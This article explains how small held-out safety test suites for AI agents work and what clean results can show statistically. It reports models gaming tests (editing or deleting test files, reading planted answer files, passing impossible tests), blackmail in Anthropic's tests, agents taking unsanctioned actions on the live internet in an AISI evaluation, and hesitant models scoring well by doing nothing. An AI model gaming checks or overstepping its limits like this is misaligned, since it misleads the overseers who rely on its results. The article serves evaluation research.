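# Small frozen test sets in AI safety: what they can and cannot show about a model

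## What is a small held-out safety suite, and what is it for?

A held-out safety suite is a set of test tasks that the developers of an AI system keep out of its training, its tuning and their own design decisions. They rerun the tasks on each new version to check that the system still avoids things it should not do, such as faking a result. Keeping the tasks separate matters because a system can get better at a test without getting better at what the test is meant to measure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw this with a test that gives a model an opportunity to blackmail someone. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test cut the blackmail rate significantly but did not improve performance on a separate, held-out assessment.

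Most of the systems tested are agents, meaning language models connected to tools that let them read files, run commands and act on the results over many steps.

### Tasks, runs and graders

Much of the vocabulary for testing agents appears in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026). A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt at a task. Runs of the same task can end differently. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs on a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A grader evaluates each run. It can be a script that checks the final files, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person.

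Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For ordinary tasks, Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced and ignoring the path it took, since agents often find valid approaches the designer did not anticipate. A safety suite cannot always follow that advice, because an agent may submit a correct answer that it copied from a file it should not have opened, and only the transcript will show this.

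A team that wants to compare versions also freezes the set by fixing the tasks, graders and settings before the runs and not editing them afterwards. (A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, makes later edits detectable.) Settings can have a large effect on results. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1% on one set of programming tasks by changing only the wording of the instructions. A test of an agent always tests the model together with the software around it, so a "new version" can be a new model or an old model with different tools.

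### Five traps and an honest task

Suppose a team has written six tasks for a coding agent, each set in a small software project. Five are traps, which offer the agent a way to look successful by cheating or breaking a rule. The agent passes a trap if it does neither. The other is an honest task, which looks like a trap but has a legitimate solution. The agent passes it by doing the work.

| Task | What the agent finds | The agent passes if |
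|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | A bug to fix, failing tests in files it can write to, and an instruction to leave those files alone | the test files are the same after the run as before, whether or not it fixed the bug |
| Readable answer file | A problem to solve by computation, with the solution in a file elsewhere in the project | it never opens that file |
| Impossible specification | A description and a test that contradict each other, with an instruction to follow the description | it leaves the contradictory test failing and reports the conflict |
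| Inventable metric | A request for a table of results, including one figure that the available scripts cannot produce | every number in the table comes from an actual run, and it reports the missing one as missing |
| Missing data | A dataset with gaps and a request for a summary | it discloses the gaps and anything it did to fill them |
| Honest task | Writable tests, an odd-looking but consistent description, complete data | its solution works, including on tests it has not seen, and it took no shortcut |

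These tests closely resemble published ones, which show how much the result depends on the exact pass condition. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put coding agents in a directory where they could edit both the test cases and the script that ran them. On one of 145 well-posed problems, Google's Gemini CLI altered the tests before testing. On five others, it deleted the test file after its solution had passed. The researchers thought the deletions were probably a trained habit of cleaning up, and did not count them as reward hacking, the usual term for scoring well by defeating the purpose of a test. The condition in the table would fail the agent in all six cases, which is a stricter choice and may be the right one.

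The answer file has a similar problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted the correct answer at a hidden location in a mock file system and used a program to flag any read of it. Across twelve models, the share of trajectories (here, short series of games) with such a read ranged from 0% to 56.3%. The program takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it would also flag an agent that opens every file to see what is there and then solves the problem without using the answer.

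An agent can pass the tests for an impossible specification only by breaking the specification. Zhong and colleagues created such tasks by changing the tests for existing programming problems so that no correct program could satisfy them. GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of the altered problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, and on 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming puzzles. A team with a single impossible task could therefore form a very different impression of a model depending on whether it built the task from a puzzle or a bug report. Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a headline cheating rate of 81% on SWE-bench for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

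The two data traps resemble checks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gave the model a small body of analysis code and datasets with a planted flaw, such as missing values or code that set broken measurements to 0. Opus 5 pointed out the problem every time. In a separate audit, Anthropic scored false completion claims, which are statements that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not, and an invented metric is a narrow case of these.

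The suite includes the honest task because an agent that refused to do anything would pass most of the traps. Anthropic saw a mild form of this problem in a test of how thoroughly a model investigates a failing computer job. The right decision in that test was always to take no action. Claude Opus 4.7 outscored the newer Claude Mythos 5 but was no more thorough, so Anthropic attributes the difference to Opus 4.7's general hesitancy.

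### Capability and regression evaluations

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic distinguishes two reasons a team might run a set of tasks. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do well. It should start at a low pass rate, on tasks the agent struggles with, so that there is room to improve. A regression evaluation checks that the agent still handles everything it used to handle. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means that something has broken.

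Once an agent passes a capability evaluation most of the time, the tasks can "graduate" into a regression suite that the team runs continuously. The blackmail test has followed a similar path. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Because scores can't improve any further, the test is now useful for detecting a relapse.

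A capability task usually becomes a regression test because developers read its transcripts and changed prompts or training until the score rose. By then the task has shaped the system, so it is no longer held out, though it can still detect a regression in that one behaviour. A team that also wants held-out tasks has to set them aside before tuning begins, and the system may score 100% on some of them from the first day. Three of the twelve models that Roth and colleagues tested, for example, never opened the hidden answer file. The five traps measure restraint more than skill, so a team would normally treat them as regression tests from the start.

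### Why the suites stay small

A safety suite does not have to be small. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes an agent safety suite of 311 tasks. For its audit of Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 investigations per model, using each of some 1,600 starting instructions twice. The K2-Horizon team built its suite by adapting tasks from five published benchmarks, which other developers may have trained on, and Anthropic could run so many investigations because an automated judge scored them. A team that wants a secret, hand-checked set cannot easily use either method, and each task it writes takes additional work.

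The agent first needs an environment with a working project and plausible files, data and tools, and every run has to begin from a clean copy. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of code changes) left by earlier runs. The environment also has to look real, because a crude mock-up may reveal only how an agent behaves in an obvious test. Making it look real is getting harder. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reproduces in the system card, Opus 5 could tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions with 95% accuracy when prompted.

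Graders fail in less visible ways. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score was 95%. Traps can also be faulty. When Zhong and colleagues had a language model write the contradictory tests, they had to discard 8.8% of one type for SWE-bench because the original correct fix, or no change at all, still passed, so the tasks were not impossible. A few faulty tasks have little effect on the result of a suite of several hundred, but a single one in a suite of six makes a sixth of the result unreliable.

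More than one person therefore has to check each task. For *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a test set for the security of coding agents, at least two researchers other than the designer reproduced each task with commercial agents and audited its instructions, environment, attack and graders. Scores from a finished suite need checking too. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has gone through the details of the evaluation and some of the transcripts.

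Secrecy makes all of this harder, because a team cannot publish its held-out tasks and let outsiders find the mistakes. Even inside the company, a task may influence the later design decisions of any developer who reviews it.

### Why 20 to 50 tasks can be enough to start

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The advice is for teams that delay testing because they think they need hundreds of tasks. They can find tasks in their bug tracker, their support queue, and the checks they already run by hand before a release. The editable-tests trap could come from one of these sources. Zhong and colleagues open their paper with a developer's complaint that an assistant had deleted the test file when tests failed.

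Anthropic's reason for the low number is that early in an agent's development each change tends to have a large and obvious effect, and large effects can be detected with few samples. Suppose a change gives an agent an even chance of failing each task it used to pass. If the tasks fail independently, the probability that 20 of them all still pass is about one in a million. If the change instead makes the agent fail each task only one time in twenty, the probability that all 20 still pass is about 36%, and the team may well miss the problem.

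Anthropic acknowledges that more mature agents may need larger and harder evaluations. A programming competition described in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how soon this happens. The organisers score each agent on 58 hidden tasks, a few more than the top of Anthropic's range. Outside analyses put the noise in a single score at around 1.5 tasks, so one score per agent cannot distinguish two agents that differ by a few tasks.

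The assumption that effects will be large is also less secure for safety than for product quality, because the misbehaviour that worries a safety team may be rare. When Anthropic monitored the use of Opus 5 inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions contained attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or the rarer attempts at illegitimate access. A rise in cheating from one run in a thousand to one in a hundred would be serious, but a suite of six or even fifty tasks would probably miss it on a single pass.

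### Two questions

A team that reruns its six tasks may want to know whether the new version has become worse on those tasks, or how the model behaves in general, including in situations nobody wrote a test for. The suite gives direct evidence on the first question. If the old version left the answer file alone in run after run and the new one keeps opening it, the team has found a change worth investigating. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "benchmark accuracy" for the pass rate on the tasks in the set and "generalized accuracy" for the pass rate across the wider population of tasks that the set represents.

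A model's results can differ sharply even between similar traps. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never read the hidden answer file, but it exploited a planted programming error in 28% of its trajectories. A team that used only the answer-file trap would have recorded a perfect score.

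## What does it show when a model passes every trap?

Suppose the agent passes all five traps, with one run at each. Its observed failure rate is 0%, but an agent that cheats on one task in ten would also pass all five 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). A failure rate of 10% is therefore still possible, and the team needs a way to work out which rates the five passes rule out.

The simplest approach is to treat the traps as independent random draws from the population of tasks the team cares about. This is the most favourable assumption the team could reasonably make, because each pass then counts as new evidence about that population. Real traps overlap, and people choose them deliberately, so five real passes are weaker evidence than the arithmetic below suggests. The count excludes the honest task because it measures something else.

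### The bound after n passes

Let p be the probability that the agent fails a task drawn at random. It passes one task with probability 1 − p and n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

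If an agent passes all five traps, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 45%, because 0.05^(1/5) is about 0.55. An agent that fails 45% of the tasks in the population the traps were drawn from would still pass all five about one time in twenty.

| Passes, with no failures | Exact upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
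| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | about 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | about 1% | 1.0% |

An agent that cheats half the time would pass all five traps only 3% of the time, so after five passes the team can be fairly confident that its agent doesn't cheat that often. But the upper bound on the agent's cheating rate falls slowly with more passes, and getting it down to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs.

The 45% figure is a 95% confidence upper bound on how often the agent cheats, not an estimate of how often it does. If the team deleted two traps, the bound would rise to 63%, but the agent would be no more dangerous. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this agent's rate is below 45%. If a team computed such bounds for many agents, then for at least 95% of them the bound would be at or above the true failure rate.

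The bound also covers only the failures that the grader catches. If the grader misses half of all failures, the recorded failure rate is half the real one, so five clean records are consistent with a real rate of up to 90%.

### The rule of three

Surgeons faced the same problem with complications that had not yet occurred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the absence of such injuries was still compatible with a true rate of 0.4% or 12% of operations.

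These figures come from the rule of three, a shortcut the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients had the event, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. The rule follows from the exact formula for that limit p, (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, or roughly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3.

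With five traps, p is not small. At p = 0.45 the logarithm is about −0.60, so replacing it with −0.45 gives a bound of 60% instead of the correct 45%. For three traps the rule gives 100%, and for two it gives 150%, which cannot be a probability. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for n above 30, though they note that it is close at n = 20, where it gives 15% against an exact 14%.

The 3/n shortcut hides some of what the suite has shown because it always errs on the high side, though this may seem harmless in safety work. Five passes are evidence against a failure rate of 50%, but a team using the shortcut would not rule that rate out.

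### An error bar of zero

Many teams would instead use the standard error-bar formula for benchmark scores. The standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/N), where θ is the observed pass rate and N is the number of tasks, and the 95% interval is θ ± 1.96 standard errors. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

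When the agent passes every trap, θ is 1 and 1 − θ is 0, so the standard error is 0. After five runs, the team would report a pass rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero. If the agent had failed one of the five traps, the interval would have run from 45% to 115%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how badly this formula does on small evaluations, using simulated data so that they knew the true pass rates. They drew 100 pass rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). For all 80,000 sets they computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time.

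The standard 95% intervals contained the true rate well under 95% of the time, and even with 100 tasks they did so only 92.5% of the time. Very small sets do much worse because they often produce all passes or all failures, and the interval then has no width and misses the true rate. When every true rate is equally likely, every score is too, so a set of three tasks gives one of these two results about half the time. With three tasks, the method can therefore be right only about half the time at best.

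Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval is an older formula designed for proportions. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the team believes before the test, and updates it with the results. Their prior treats every pass rate as equally likely. They are less keen on the exact method, known as Clopper–Pearson, because it tends to give intervals wider than the stated confidence requires. For five passes out of five, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

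| Method | Failure rates in the interval |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0% only |
| Wilson | 0% to 43% |
| Bayesian, every rate equally likely at the start | 0.4% to 46% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 52% |

The exact interval reaches 52% here, compared with 45% in the earlier table, because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When a model passes every trap, only the upper end is uncertain, so the one-sided bound in the earlier table can use the full 5%.

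Statisticians disagree about the exact method. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, a medical paper on rare adverse effects, recommends it whenever a study has few or no events. For a five-trap suite the choice makes little difference, since all three usable methods give intervals that include failure rates above 40%. When the claim is about safety, an interval that is slightly too wide is also less harmful than one that is too narrow.

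The choice of prior matters more if the team wants a single best guess. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, the average rate after five passes is 1 in 7, or 14%. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 1 in 12, or 8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that supposedly neutral priors can conflict in this way, and that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used as estimates in later calculations. The paper recommends putting what is already known into the prior. A safety team could use the record of earlier versions, but with only five new results, its answer would depend mostly on that record and on whether the new version resembles the old ones.

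### Ten runs out of 122

Five runs can easily miss a serious problem. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber evaluation 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations.

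That is a rate of 8.2%. At that rate, the probability of seeing no such action in five independent runs is (112/122)^5, or about 65%. A team with five runs would probably have missed the behaviour and might have called the agents well behaved. It would have needed about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

The pooled rate also combines models with very different results. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and nine of the ten affected ones, a rate of 21%. At that rate, five runs would all be unaffected about 31% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run in 35, so five of its runs would all be unaffected about 87% of the time. The other five models had no affected runs, but they had only 44 runs in total. Even if all five had the same failure rate, that rate could be as high as 6.6% given 44 unaffected runs.

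These calculations assume the runs were independent, but some were not. AISI found that one agent had left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents discovered and used. Most of the incidents belonged to a single connected line of activity, so the 8.2% is less precise than a rate from 122 independent runs would be.

### Why one failure counts for more than five passes

AISI wrote that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", but that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other contexts. Both statements are reasonable because a failure and a pass support different kinds of claim.

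A single verified failure refutes the claim that an agent never does something. This holds even if the team hand-picked the task or needed a thousand attempts, because the refutation doesn't depend on random sampling. Passes can only gradually make a high failure rate less plausible. An agent that never cheats will always pass five traps, but one that cheats on one task in a hundred will also pass all five about 95% of the time, so five passes barely help to tell them apart.

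The failure has to be real, not the product of a faulty grader or task. In some runs of AISI's evaluation, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

A failure shows that the agent can behave this way, but not how often it does. If the agent fails one trap out of five, the one-sided 95% bounds on its failure rate are 1% and 66%.

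### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Simple counting needs so many runs that several research groups have looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from fewer. Ordinary tests miss this behaviour partly because they often take only one answer to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers had it choose words at random according to their probabilities and took 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on single answers, but 64% with 10,000 answers per request.

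Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. If they had simply counted 500 answers and found none harmful, they would have had an upper bound of 0.6%, which is sixty times higher.

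The method requires access to the model's internals, and it relies on the altered copy producing the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave across many more requests than they had tested. For each request they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that a single attempt produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and much of the risk came from the few largest.

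To predict how large the largest probability would become, they converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. Let S be the share of requests that score above some level. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives conditions under which ln S falls roughly in a straight line as that level rises, when the level is high. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test of, say, 1,000 requests and extended it to the score that only one request in 100,000 would exceed.

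The forecasts were useful but rough. In tests with requests for dangerous information, the predicted probability for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, as people trying to misuse a model usually do. A suite of five traps also has too few scores for the method, which needs ten to fit the line.

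*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also relies on a known population to estimate how often twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. It searches for prompts that trigger the behaviour, but the probability it reports is for prompts drawn from a chosen reference distribution.

OpenAI has the advantage of a record of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and had the new model write its own. They used automated graders to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the predicted rates with the actual rates after release. Across several releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

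Some predictions were much worse. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The simulation was also not clearly better than simply guessing that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, and did better where rates had changed substantially. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Their method also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones and that the graders are accurate.

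OpenAI does not expect even this approach to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one. If it found none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in a million, thirty times the true rate. For failures that rare, OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke them.

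## Why do a few tasks say little about general performance, however often they are run?

Running an existing trap again takes far less work than writing a new one, so a team with five traps may run each one 20 times. If the agent passes all 100 runs, putting n = 100 into the formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, compared with 45% after passing each trap once.

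The 3% bound is correct for the agent's average failure rate on these five traps, but not for the population the traps came from. An agent might always cheat on 45% of the traps in that population and never cheat on the others. It would have about a one in twenty chance of passing five traps chosen at random, and if it did, it would pass them every time the team repeated the test. The other 95 runs add no information about such an agent, and the results don't rule it out, so the bound for the population is still 45%.

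### One score, two error bars

In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the probability that an agent passes a task in a single run, averaged over the tasks in the set. Generalized accuracy is the same probability averaged over the whole population of tasks.

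A team will usually estimate both with the same number, the share of runs that the agent passed. The likely error of that estimate differs between the two, and a short derivation shows why.

Suppose a team draws n tasks at random and runs each of them k times. Luck enters the score in two ways. First, the team may happen to draw easy or hard tasks. If the pass rates p_i have variance B across the population, the average of n of them has variance B/n. Second, each run is like the toss of a biased coin. A single run of task i has variance p_i(1 − p_i). If W is the average of that quantity over the population, the nk runs together contribute W/(nk). The two kinds of luck are independent, so their variances add:

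variance of the score = B/n + W/(nk)

This is the variance for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so only the second term applies. The number of reruns, k, appears only in the second term, so rerunning cannot reduce the first.

Take an agent whose pass rate averages 70% across the population, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between tasks. Then B is 0.3² = 0.09. W is the average of p minus the average of p², which is 0.7 − (0.7² + 0.09) = 0.12. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

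| Design | Total runs | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 1 run each | 5 | 20.5 points | 15.5 points |
| 5 tasks, 20 runs each | 100 | 13.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 13.4 points | 0 |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 100 | 7.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |

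Three of these designs use 100 runs and measure benchmark accuracy equally well. For generalized accuracy, the 100 runs on five tasks are about as informative as one run on each of 11 different tasks. Even unlimited reruns of those five tasks would be less informative than one run on each of 12 different tasks.

Even 13.9 points is optimistic, because it assumes the team already knows how much pass rates vary between tasks. If the team estimates this variation from its own five tasks, the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes 2.78, and a 95% interval extends about 38 points on either side of the score.

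### When the number of tasks matters less

The example depends on the assumed spread between tasks. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 30, five tasks run 20 times each would give a standard error of about 5 points, almost as low as 100 tasks run once each. Misbehaviour could in principle vary this little between tasks. If an agent had a general tendency to cheat that appeared about equally in every situation, almost any trap would measure it.

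The evidence so far suggests otherwise. GPT-5.4, for example, resisted one of the traps set by Roth and colleagues but not another. Five tasks are also too few to settle the question for a particular agent. Even if pass rates followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one observed on five tasks. And if the agent passes every run, the observed spread is zero, so the estimated error bar for generalized accuracy is also zero.

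Two tests with the same average score can differ in whether the score depends more on chance variation in the models' answers or on which questions were chosen. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more between questions. Rerunning the table problems would therefore do less to support a general claim than rerunning the logic problems.

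### An unseen population of questions

Statisticians in other fields have long treated test items as a sample. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied this idea to language models by assuming that a test's questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. Under this assumption, the score is evidence of the model's underlying skill as well as its performance on those particular questions, and the variance splits into the same two parts as above.

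In Miller's example, pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, four times by a half, and six times by five ninths. No number of reruns can cut it by more than two thirds. He therefore recommends rerunning only until the within-question part of the variance is small compared with the between-question part. In the five-task example, going from five runs per task to 20 reduces the standard error only from 15.1 to 13.9 points, so the team would do better to use those 75 extra runs on new tasks.

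Some teams try to remove the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. Miller advises against this unless the team wants to study the model at the lower setting. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the more probable answer, so it will always get right a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the variation between runs, but in Miller's example it triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which rerunning the test cannot reduce.

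Keller and colleagues compared ways of computing error bars on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier models. They used BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but the intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they allow for random selection of questions when the questions are fixed.

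A second method runs each question several times and separates the two kinds of variation, as the formula above does. A third uses a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. It gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but it relies on more assumptions, including one about how question difficulty varies in the population. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, a team can report that one model did better on the test, but it hasn't shown that the model is better at that kind of task.

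### Tasks from the same source

The calculations above assume that each task is a separate draw from the population, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading test, has about 9,600 questions but fewer than 600 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between scores on questions from the same source. In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP and almost twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages.

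Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ measures how alike tasks from the same source are. Shared sources cause no loss when ρ is 0, and every task after the first from a given source is redundant when ρ is 1. Repeated runs are an extreme case of the same problem, where each task is a source and m is the number of runs per task. In the five-task example ρ is 0.43, which gives a design effect of about 9 and reduces 100 runs to the 11 or so mentioned earlier.

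*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template and generates variants with different details. A small mathematics model attempted the problems, and Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success, so a second variant of the same template added little information.

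The ordinary error bars did not reveal the problem. They were about equally wide in both designs, but the share of 95% intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Qiu calculates that a team limited to 20 templates would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2% by going from five variants to ten.

Sources matter much less on some benchmarks. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-report benchmark, come from 12 software repositories. For a typical system, the repository explained only 3.4% of the variation in results. With 40 tasks, the standard deviation was 7.1 points when Qiu drew them at random and 9.0 points when he took 20 from each of two repositories.

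A team cannot reliably correct for this from the small set alone. The standard remedy is to resample whole sources and see how much the score changes, but the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu instead used earlier results from ten other systems on the same 500 tasks to predict how much concentrating the tasks would increase the standard deviation for a typical new system. With two or more repositories, the prediction was within about 3% of the median. Individual systems varied more, and he warns that ρ is specific to each combination of model and benchmark.

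A team writing five traps will be tempted to put them all in one realistic software project that it has already built. If a detail such as an implausible company name reveals that the project is a test, an agent that notices may behave well on all five traps for that one reason. The five passes would then count, in effect, as a single observation.

Larger suites have the same problem. METR, a research non-profit, estimates an AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task that the system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human professional. Its recent public data contain 24,008 runs, but these cover 228 tasks from 79 families. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses the data and computes confidence intervals by resampling task families, so that repeated runs do not make the intervals artificially narrow.

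A claim about only part of the range rests on even fewer tasks. A system's record on ten-minute tasks is weak evidence about tasks that take days, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Later work that uses the results can leave this uncertainty out. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, then extends the trend to tasks that take a person a working year. It calculates uncertainty bands by resampling the models 10,000 times, and acknowledges that these do not include uncertainty about METR's sample of tasks.

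### Nobody draws traps at random

All these formulas describe the error from random sampling, but a safety team does not choose its traps at random. Someone thinks of ways an agent might cheat and keeps the ideas that the team can build and grade. The average over these traps may therefore differ systematically from the population average, a problem called selection bias. The standard error does not include this bias, and adding more runs or more tasks chosen the same way will not reduce it.

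The bias could go in either direction. A designer who copies well-known incidents may choose situations where agents cheat unusually often. But developers also read about those incidents and may have trained their models not to repeat them, in which case the tests would make an agent look safer than it is. The team cannot tell from the results alone which has happened.

Even a mechanical selection rule can cause bias. In the SWE-bench experiments, Qiu first chose repositories with equal probability and then tasks within them, which gave small repositories as much weight as large ones. This made the average score 3 to 4 points too low. He could measure the error because he had results for all 500 tasks, whereas a team with five traps has no complete list to check against.

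The population that the tasks represent may also be unclear. Keller and colleagues define it as the potential items similar to those in the benchmark, which is reasonably clear for a few hundred science questions. But five traps could stand for coding tasks with an explicit prohibition, coding tasks with any available shortcut, or every situation in which an agent could fake a result. The same agent might cheat on 2% of the first group and 40% of the last, and both figures would be generalized failure rates.

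Designers also cannot reliably judge by eye whether a set is balanced. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

A team that wants to make a general claim can define the population first. It might list 12 shortcuts, 10 software projects and 5 ways of wording the instructions, then build traps from a random sample of the 600 possible combinations. The error bars would then have a clear meaning, though only for those 600 combinations. Williams and colleagues had a more natural population in OpenAI's record of past conversations, but a new kind of agent has no such record.

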